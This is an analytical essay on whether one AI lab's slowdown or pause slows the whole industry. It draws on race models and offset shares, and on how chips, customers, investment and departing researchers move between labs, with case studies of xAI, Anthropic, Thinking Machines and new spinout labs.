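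One lab's near-total halt delays the end of the takeoff period by about two months, while a rule holding every lab to the same research share would delay it by 51 months. The halt has a much larger effect on research effort. The slowed lab gives up 50 points of research share and its rivals give up 15 each, so the industry loses 80 of its original 150 points. The offset share is minus 60%, which means that the rivals' reaction adds 60% to the slowed lab's own loss. The capability frontier is still barely delayed, because each rival advances independently and has lost less than a third of its own research.

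In Gan's model, all three labs start level. If the lab that stopped had been ahead, the delay would also include the time its rivals needed to catch up to where it stopped. The model also leaves out what labs learn from one another, so it doesn't count what the rivals would no longer learn from the lab that stopped.

The probability of a catastrophe falls by 18 points, from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of the fall comes directly from the one lab's slowdown, because Gan assigns a third of the danger to each lab, and a lab that almost stops removes nearly all of its own third. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only about four points.

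One lab's restraint would be less useful if the danger depended only on the most advanced model, so that a second or third lab at the same level added none. The probability would then fall only because the rivals take two months longer. If the rivals still chose 35%, the probability would be about 71%.

The rivals' reaction also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats his main calculation with the probability of this danger set at 25% instead of 75%. The labs then have less danger to hold them back, so to make them choose a 50% research share, he has to assume that a head start helps much less. Under that assumption, one lab's slowdown hardly changes the others' odds of winning, so they would probably carry on at almost the same pace. In the surveys of AI researchers that he cites, the median probability is 5 to 10%, lower than in either of his cases.

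In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it for the whole takeoff period, whereas real labs can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more capable of their two AIs is ahead of safety research. In the equilibrium where the firms show restraint, the leader pauses once it is too far ahead of safety research, but the follower continues at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The follower earns more by improving its AI, and doing so adds no danger while the leader's is still more capable. The follower has a reason to pause only once the two are level.

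If real labs behaved like this, a pause by the leading lab would not slow its closest rival until the rival caught up. After that, their pace would depend on whether they were willing to hold back together.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that caution can spread. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people into two-player races. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice increased the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied.

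Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the full analysis. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead. These results fit the idea that a lab slows down when its rival becomes more cautious or when the lab itself has a comfortable lead.

These results are weak evidence about AI labs. The researchers had planned to test whether higher risks or a dislike of risk made people more careful, and found no clear effect of either. They looked at the opponent's behaviour only afterwards, and the effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant. Each player also risked only their own setback, so neither had to worry that the other would cause a disaster for both. But a real lab might copy its rivals for the same reason the players did, to avoid falling behind.

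### Fewer labs or more labs

The number of competitors falls permanently when a lab closes or merges with another, and may rise when researchers leave to found a new company. In Gan's main calculation, progress is generally faster with more labs. Two labs choose a research share of 11% and take about 28 months, three choose 50% and take 18 months, and four or five choose 95% and take about 15 months.

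Labs race harder when there are more of them for two reasons. With each new lab, there is one more competitor that a head start could beat to the prize. Each lab also contributes a smaller share of the total danger, so it gives less weight to the danger it adds. To accept a month's delay, a lab requires a safety gain of 5.0% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four.

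Two labs choose 11% when a third lab has gone, but 35% when the third lab is still there and doing almost nothing, even though the competition is nearly the same in both cases. The difference comes from Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. When one of three labs disappears, each of the others becomes responsible for half of the danger instead of a third, and so takes more care.

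It seems more natural to assume that a lab's own models are just as dangerous after a competitor closes, and Gan also gives a formula for this case. With two labs, the formula gives almost the same incentives as when the third lab does almost no research, so the two labs would choose about 35% and finish in about 20 months, not 28. A fourth or fifth lab would no longer speed things up, because each lab's chance of the prize would be so small that it would have slightly less reason to hurry than with three.

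The number of labs also affects how much compute each one has, but Gan's model leaves this effect out. When one of its three labs closes, the other two get none of its chips, staff or ideas. A new lab starts with as much compute as the established ones and takes no chips or researchers from them.

Suppose instead that the labs always share the chips of the original three. Each lab then has 50% more compute with two labs than with three, and 25% less with four. The table shows how this would change the finishing dates if the labs kept the research shares Gan calculated. It also shows the case where each lab's danger stays the same. Only the dates in the second column are Gan's results, and the others are calculations from his formulas.

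| Number of labs | Gan's main result | Labs share the chips of three | Each lab's danger stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 months | 25 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| 5 | 15 months | 17 months | 20 months |

With both changes, closing one of three labs would have almost no effect. The remaining two would choose lower research shares but have more chips, so they would still finish in about 18 months. Adding a fourth lab would delay the finish to about 20 months, because the same chips would be spread more thinly. These figures are rough, since labs with more or less compute might choose different research shares, but they show that Gan's result about the number of labs depends heavily on where the danger and the chips go.

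Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that draw on a shared pool of resources and race to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms split a fixed pool, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

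Their result suggests that a lab's collapse could slow AI even if rivals took over all of its chips. For example, suppose three labs have 100 units of compute each and put half into speed, for a total of 150. One closes and the other two take over its compute. If they then feel able to cut the share they put into speed to 40%, the total falls to 120. The rivals' more relaxed pace would cancel part of the gain from the extra chips.

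Each of the two labs in this example now puts 60 units into speed, though, up from 50. Whether AI slows down depends on whether progress comes from the industry's total effort or from the best-equipped lab. In the patent models, any firm might get lucky, so the total matters most. Gan's model has no luck, so a lab's date depends only on its own compute. The total probably matters more for finding new ideas, which any lab might do, while very large training runs need many chips in one place.

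Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also considered a lab that holds back without closing. According to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, in which rivals may slow down, speed up or do nothing. Judging by both models, a slowdown probably has to last to have much effect, since Gan's slowed lab also keeps its research share low throughout. Rivals that expect a pause to end in a few weeks have little reason to change their plans.

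In the economists' model, if the number of firms is above a certain level, they may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. One lab's departure could matter more than usual if it brought the number of firms below that level, but the real threshold is unknown.

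Gan's fourth lab starts with the compute of a frontier lab, but very few new companies would. In his model, a spinout that would finish two years after three evenly matched labs has only about a 5% chance of winning the prize, so the three would race much as they did before. They would react just as little if a lab that far behind closed.

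## Where a weakened lab's chips, customers and investment go

In Gan's model of the race, a lab's chips disappear when it closes. In reality, rivals can take over the lab's chips, customers and investors, though at different speeds.

### Chips

A large data centre can take years to build, so over a few months the industry is limited to roughly the chips it already has. If one lab can't make good use of its chips, a rival may pay to take them over. This happened in 2026 to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February.

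xAI had built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models, but had filled it with several types of Nvidia chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the mixture made the site unsuitable for training Grok. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company also had trouble connecting it to its other data centres. xAI moved the work to a newer site, Colossus 2, and many chips at the old one stood idle. The company was short of people too. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026) reports that its pretraining team, which handles the first main stage of training, shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to May 2026.

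Anthropic, by contrast, was short of compute. In early 2026 its revenue and usage were growing 80-fold a year, when it had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had already tightened its usage limits at busy hours (Alderson, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, 2026). In May it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, and expected to have them within the month. If each chip counts as one H100, Epoch AI's estimates of the labs' compute at the end of 2025 imply that the deal added about 18% to Anthropic's total and took away more than a third of xAI's.

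Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion for computing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Anthropic has since enlarged the contract, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, and Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 chips.

| Contract with SpaceX | Full monthly payment | Runs until | Total |
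|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | nearly $45 billion |
| Anthropic, enlarged | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | about $30 billion |

A lab that rents out its chips can get them back. Either side could end SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic at 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), and Musk has said that he might reclaim the capacity. But the rent may also tempt a struggling lab to do less research. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that SpaceX now earns most of its AI revenue by renting out computing capacity. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that by late November, rent from those two companies made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue,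 and Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine.

xAI's transfer of Colossus 1 to Anthropic probably sped up AI progress a little. The direct loss to xAI was small because the idle chips had contributed nothing to its progress. Anthropic mainly used the chips to raise its customers' usage limits. Higher limits don't make the next model more capable, but the extra chips gave Anthropic less reason to take chips away from its researchers.

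If a whole lab failed, rivals would have to serve its customers as well. Suppose the lab had used half its chips for research and half to serve customers, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. Rivals that took over all its chips and customers would need about half the chips to serve those customers and could use the other half for research, which would replace all the lost research compute.

In practice they would probably replace less. A sudden glut of chips would lower rental prices and attract companies that don't work on frontier models. Labs would also need time to adapt their software to unfamiliar chips. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

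A lab that only pauses its training keeps its chips. In September 2026, OpenAI had paused some training runs and was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. It isn't publicly known whether chips from the paused runs went to customers, safety research or something else.

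### Customers

Many business customers can leave an AI provider quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models handled 13% of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in April 2026 and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Developers may have moved cheap, routine work to open models and kept paying Anthropic for harder tasks.

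Other customers would find it harder to move. In a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, an automation company, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, which cites the poll, also describes a real interruption in summer 2026, when the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models. Anthropic could comply in time only by switching those models off for everyone. According to one software executive, teams that had prepared for such an event barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble.

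A lab that falls behind may lose new business before it loses existing customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to users' dislike of several Claude models.

Lost revenue matters more to research now than it did a year ago. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's analysis of the filing Anthropic published before its IPO.

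| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | about $0.02 billion | about $10.8 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |

In early 2025, investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's research compute. A year later, customers brought in enough to pay for it, with several billion dollars left to put towards salaries and other costs. If Anthropic had then lost a tenth of its revenue, it would have had about $1.1 billion less to spend, equal to 18% of its research compute bill. A rival with similar costs that won those customers would have gained about the same amount.

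Losing customers could at first leave the weakened lab with more chips for research. It has already paid for the chips that served those customers, and its researchers can use them until money runs short. The rival that gains the customers has to find chips to serve them and may have to take some from its own research.

### Investment

Investors who give up on one lab may fund its rivals or companies founded by its former staff, unless they have lost faith in AI as a whole. Share prices can help to show which has happened, if they are compared with the market on the day of the news:

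**relative return = change in company's share price − change in market index**

If a rival's relative return is positive, investors probably expect it to gain.

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, a one-day record. Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell 17% too, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 3%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4% and Microsoft fell 2%, but Meta rose 2%.

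Investors seem to have feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, which would hurt chip sellers more than chip buyers. Nvidia regained about 9% the next day, so investors may have overreacted at first. The event is a poor test of what happens when a lab slows down, because investors were reacting to a rival's success. It does show that "AI shares" can fall without investors turning against the labs.

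The pauses of 2026 offer no such test for the labs that paused, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time and had no public share price. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak, but over the same weeks its growth slowed and it cut its prices. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known, the estimate of its value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. thezvi thinks the fall was small because traders already knew that the company had been through a difficult period.

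A lower valuation also takes time to slow research. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could have kept operating for some time without raising more.

The labs' finances are so entangled that trouble at one could easily spread to several. Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic, supply its compute and resell its models. If Anthropic failed, Google might gain customers for Gemini but lose an investment and a large computing customer. SpaceX would lose about $9.3 billion a quarter in rent once the enlarged contract is running in full. That is nearly half of the $19.6 billion it invested in the third quarter of 2026, mostly in computing, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. The International Monetary Fund fears that disappointing profits from AI could cause share prices to fall, make debts harder to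 repay and wipe out promised revenue at the same time.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

Labs commit to paying for compute years before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's obligations, most of them for computing, total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and payments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

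Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier total of $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the chips. A lab in this position saves little money by pausing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that slower growth could also leave it short of cash and more likely to default.

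A lab with such contracts can briefly pause training and still pay its bills, as long as customers want more than it can supply. The contracts oblige it to pay for chips, but it can use them to serve customers instead of training new models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the investors behind such contracts are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down, but this seems too strong for a short pause.

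A long pause would be harder to afford. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Many customers move to Anthropic's newest model whenever one comes out, so six months without a release wouldn't necessarily lose it that 80%. But if rivals kept releasing better models, more and more customers would have a reason to leave.

### Do chips or people limit progress?

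If compute alone determines AI progress, any competent rival that took over a failed lab's chips would make as much progress with them as the failed lab would have. The extra chips would help rivals little if progress depends on skilled people and their ideas.

Suppose a lab with 30% of the industry's chips and 30% of its researchers closes, and rivals take over all the chips. The table shows how the offset share depends on what limits progress and how many of the researchers join rivals. In the middle row, progress is proportional to √(chips × people).

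| What limits progress | No researchers join rivals | Half join rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 100% | 100% |
| Chips and people equally | 46% | 74% |
| People only | 0% | 50% |

In the middle row, if no researchers join rivals, the industry still uses all its chips but has only 70% of its people. Progress falls from 100 to √(100 × 70), or about 84. It would have fallen to 70 if nobody had reused the chips, so reusing them recovers 14 of the 30 points.

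Labs' spending suggests that compute matters a lot. Anthropic's bill for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, and it probably would not have spent so much if extra experiments were of little use. The company also says it has consistently had more demand than compute, but this is mainly evidence of a shortage for customers. A lab could be turning customers away even if its research were limited by a lack of good ideas.

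xAI's difficulties suggest that people matter too. At the end of 2025 it had about half as much compute as Anthropic, yet Grok has attracted much less attention than its rivals' models, and xAI could not use all of its chips. Its badly matched hardware was partly to blame, so we can't tell how much better it would have done with more researchers.

In an online debate about what would happen if the major labs disappeared, one participant expected other companies to take over building and selling large models, but doubted that those companies would know which research leads to AGI. Investors could replace the lost money fairly quickly, though perhaps not the labs' judgment about which research to pursue.

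Chips and people probably both matter, so the middle row seems the most realistic. Chips are also more useful in a lab with skilled people and too little compute than in one with plenty of compute and too few skilled people, which is why the Colossus transfer may have helped progress. If AI does more of the research itself, which thezvi describes as Anthropic's core business plan, extra chips could replace some of the missing researchers.

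### Compute that piles up during a pause

A lab's compute can keep growing while its research is paused. SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to September 2026, and labs with long contracts are due to receive more. When a lab resumes research, it can therefore progress faster than it did before the pause and make up part of the delay.

In Gan's race model, growing compute doubles a lab's pace every year. Suppose a lab that would have finished the takeoff period in 18 months stops research for six months while its compute keeps growing. The figures below are calculated from Gan's assumptions and don't appear in his paper.

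| When the six-month pause begins | Lab finishes after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20.4 months | 2.4 months |
| After 9 months | 21.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Just before the finish | 24 months | 6 months |

If the lab pauses for six months at the start, it loses six months of relatively slow progress, which it can make up in 2.4 months at the faster pace it reaches later. A pause near the end delays the lab by the full six months, because it has no time left to catch up.

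The lab could also make up lost time by using more of its chips for research when it restarts. If it paused at the start and then raised research's share from 50% to 95%, it would finish in 17.5 months, slightly sooner than if it had never paused and stayed at 50%. But it would have no chips left to serve customers, and few labs could afford that for long.

If people are the main limit, the extra chips would help less, although researchers could use the pause to work out what to try next. The lab must also be able to afford new chips during the pause. A pause that drove away customers or investors could stop the lab's compute from growing, and if all the labs paused together, the whole industry might order fewer chips. If the lab's compute stopped growing for the same six months, it would finish six months late no matter when the pause began.

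## What researchers who left AI labs went on to do

A researcher can leave a lab within weeks, but the lab's chips may be under contract for years. How much a departure slows AI progress overall depends mainly on whether the researcher joins a rival lab, starts a new one, does other AI work or leaves the field.

People who have left OpenAI since 2024 have joined a competitor, founded a new lab, applied AI to another field, and moved into forecasting and policy. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and OpenAI's chief scientist, founded a new lab called Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Miles Wang left to use AI to discover drugs. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was in talks to raise $200 million for a company that had no name or product. Daniel Kokotajlo,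 who worked on governance, quit in April 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals and doesn't build models.

The news site Infobae reviewed departures from OpenAI up to August 2026 and found that people left for many reasons, including disagreements about safety, cancelled projects, poor health and better offers. Many of those who left joined competitors or founded companies, so most of their knowledge stayed in the industry. But the review covers well-known people, and ordinary researchers may not follow the same pattern.

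### What leavers can take with them

Researchers who leave an AI lab take their skills and a lot of unwritten knowledge with them. They know which experiments failed, how to rescue a training run that goes wrong, which promising results turned out to be luck, and whom to hire.

Famous researchers can raise money on their reputation alone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised more than $1 billion for AMI Labs when it had 12 employees, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. The $3.5 billion valuation comes to about $290 million per employee. A report by the investment firm Leonis Capital, carried in Chinese in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), compares funding such companies to an auction of people who have left big labs. If a company has no revenue or product, investors look at who founded it and who is willing to join.

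Researchers who leave a lab can't take its chips, code or data. They also lose most of their team, unless nearly everyone leaves together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. So those who start a new company have to spend months rebuilding tools their old lab already had.

Most of the leading labs are based in California, where leaving is easy because a state law dating back to 1872 voids almost all non-compete agreements, contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for employers to try to enforce such agreements signed in other states. A lab can still sue a former employee who takes trade secrets, but California courts won't block a new job merely because the person might use them. In Britain, Google DeepMind has kept some researchers away from rivals for up to a year on full pay. Labs in California have to rely mostly on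 pay to keep staff, especially shares that staff lose if they leave too soon.

The effect on overall progress could depend on where departing researchers go. Suppose again that progress is proportional to √(chips × people). If a lab with 100 units of chips and 100 researchers loses 20 researchers, its progress falls from 100 to √(100 × 80), or about 89.4, a direct loss of 10.6 points.

| Where the 20 researchers go | Progress gained there | Offset share |
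|---|---|---|
| A rival with 100 units of chips and 100 researchers | 9.5 | 90% |
| A new lab with 2 units of chips | 6.3 | 60% |
| A new lab with 0.5 units of chips | 3.2 | 30% |
| Other AI work, or out of the field | 0 | 0% |

The new labs do surprisingly well because a few chips are very valuable to people who have almost none. But these figures measure total research effort. Twenty people with 2 units of chips can't train a model as good as the best one, so at first they advance the frontier only if a bigger lab uses their ideas. The lab they left can also hire replacements, which reduces the direct loss.

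### The new labs

Estimates of the number of these companies vary, partly because definitions differ. Leonis Capital counts 119 "neolabs", including makers of robots and scientific tools, that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 that had raised $23 billion over two years, and that fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. *the rise of the neolab*, by Radical Ventures, an investor in such companies, counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion in funding over three years.

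The table covers Anthropic, Mistral and six of the best-funded labs founded since 2024.

| Lab | Founders' former employer | Founded or launched | Money raised | Latest known state | Reached the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2021 | probably over $100 billion | Publicly traded, worth about $1.2 trillion | Yes, in March 2024 |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind, Meta | 2023 | about €2.8 billion by September 2025 | Sells its own models | No |
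| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | June 2024 | about $8 billion | No product as of July 2026 | No |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | 2024 | at least $2 billion | Working on an open model in January 2026 | No |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | February 2025 | $2 billion | Released its second generation of models in November 2026 | No |
| AMI Labs | Meta | early 2026 | over $1 billion | Doing early research in March 2026 | No |
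| Mirendil | Anthropic | June 2026 | $1.2 billion | Raised most of its money in November 2026 | No |
| Discovery Loop | Google | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Has a founding team of 43 | No |

Anthropic's total is inferred from the $131 billion it held in June 2026, because only a small part of that could have come from its sales up to then. SSI's total includes $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Bloomberg reported that amount, but Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*.

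Project Prometheus raised $6.2 billion, more than most of these labs, but it isn't in the table because its co-founder Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, did not come from an AI lab. Several smaller companies are spinouts. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that Humans&, which wants AI to help people work together, raised $480 million in January 2026. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) describes Emulate, whose founders worked on simulated worlds at Google DeepMind.

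Many of the new labs have goals other than building a better chatbot. LeCun thinks language models will never be truly intelligent because they can't plan ahead, and AMI Labs is looking for an alternative. Mirendil wants to speed up research in fields such as biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean leads, has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops" since August, as EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports.

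SSI has spent two years on a secret line of research. Sutskever says it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works (The Decoder, *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*). SSI expects its deal with Nvidia to give it ten times as much compute within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

A lab of this kind could speed up AI a lot without ever topping an index, if larger labs copied something it discovered. Its talented researchers could also spend several years on an idea that doesn't work, which would slow frontier progress slightly compared with their staying where they were.

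### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. The founders also included the GPT-3 paper's lead author and several of the people who had discovered that language models improve predictably with size. They took no model or chips with them, but few people knew more about building large language models.

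They also left when building a frontier model was relatively cheap. The $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021 was more than twice what OpenAI had spent on compute for GPT-3, which was still one of the best models. Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022. In March 2024, about three years after it was founded, Anthropic set its first record on Epoch AI's capability index with Claude 3 Opus, ending GPT-4's long lead.

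One view is that the founders added a competitor to the race. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI to have the best model. When SSI started, an online commenter described a disturbing pattern: people leave a lab, found another that promises to be safer, and then give in to the same commercial pressures. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar complaint about the company. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic's leaders understand the danger but keep racing because they believe nobody else would act responsibly.

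The other view is that Anthropic's founders put a more cautious lab at the frontier. Anthropic finished a version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't release a chatbot until March 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. It has also given safety researchers who leave OpenAI over disagreements, such as Leike, another place to work.

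Both views can be right, because a new lab can speed up the industry while making the average lab more careful. The effect on speed depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would have had more chips in 2021 and 2022 than a new company could afford, so their departure may have slowed AI a little at first.

The effect probably reversed once Anthropic had a competitive model and billions of dollars to spend. But only part of its output is a net gain for the industry. Without Anthropic, Amazon and Google, which supply much of its compute, would have found other uses for at least some of those chips, and many of its researchers would now be working for its rivals. Even Claude 3 Opus, its first model to set a record, may not have brought the frontier forward by much. About ten weeks after its release, in May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which did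 better on several standard tests. Unless competition from Anthropic hurried that release, the world would have had a comparable model by then anyway.

Anthropic now trades the lead with OpenAI, which makes it hard to defend the claim that Anthropic made AI development more cautious without speeding it up. That claim was plausible in 2022, when Anthropic was holding back the release of its chatbot.

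### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with several colleagues. The company raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation before releasing a product. In October it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models to their own tasks.

Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab, left for Meta late in 2025. In January 2026, three more members of the founding team, including two cofounders, returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two other researchers were leaving that same week, one of them for OpenAI.

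Pay seems to have been the main reason people left. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that some of them had received "insane packages" to return. Shares in a new lab may one day be worth billions, but staff at Google and Meta can sell their shares within months. New labs may also struggle to get enough chips, since Nvidia gives priority to its biggest customers. Some staff had also been frustrated that Thinking Machines had no clear plan for its products, though this had reportedly improved by the time of the departures.

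The same former researcher suggested that OpenAI might also have wanted to make it harder for Thinking Machines to raise money, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. If so, it didn't work for long. By September 2026, investors were discussing a new round of at least $1 billion that would value the company at more than $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*.

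Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, 17 months after the company began. That was faster than Anthropic, which took about two years to release its first chatbot. Inkling was large, with 975 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). But the company admitted that it was not the best model available, according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026).

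A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports the company's claim that the model scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's index. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored 51 earlier in the year. The gap is large, though the two scores may not be exactly comparable because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index. Inkling 2 Small is also probably not the best model the company could build, since it uses fewer parameters than the first Inkling.

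The founders returned to OpenAI after one to two years away, which partly reversed the effect of their departure on the industry. While away, they helped build a company that still operates without them. Frontier AI development may therefore have lost some of their work, but the industry gained another lab.

### How many new labs reach the frontier?

Labs founded since 2024 are too new to reveal much about the success rate, because Anthropic needed three years to reach the frontier and none of them is that old. A fairer group is the best-known companies that former lab staff founded between 2019 and 2023 to train their own language models: Cohere, Anthropic, Character.AI, Adept, Inflection and Mistral. Only Anthropic has reached the frontier. The leaders of Character.AI, Adept and Inflection returned to big companies in 2024, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft, respectively, hired them.

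One success in six is a rate of 17%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64%, and even that assumes the six are typical. Counting xAI as a spinout would make it two successes in seven. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, and he hired researchers from several labs when he started xAI in 2023, but he also had a fortune that ordinary departing researchers don't have.

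The uncertainty greatly affects what we should expect from the six labs in the table that started in 2024 or later. If each independently had a 17% chance of reaching the frontier, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would, compared with only 11% if each had a 2% chance.

The odds are probably worse now than they were for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. At that rate, the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised would last about two months. All the money that Leonis Capital counted for 119 labs is only about a third more than the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in a single year under its existing contracts.

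On the other hand, a new lab can now start from strong open-weight models and well-known methods, and investors are much more willing to fund research. Kahn and Goldman point out that young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models that compete with those of the leading labs. These companies didn't have to outbid OpenAI and Meta for the same researchers, as a San Francisco spinout would.

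New labs founded by departing researchers are unlikely to offset much of a slowdown within two or three years, unless they find ideas that the leading labs can use. Rivals that hire departing researchers can put them to work on frontier models much sooner. A wave of departures would therefore slow frontier progress more if the researchers all founded companies than if they all joined Google DeepMind, at least until one of the new companies caught up.

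### What the departures cost OpenAI

OpenAI lost many of its most senior researchers in 2024. Sutskever and Leike left in May. John Schulman, a cofounder, left in August, and Murati left in September, along with two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph.

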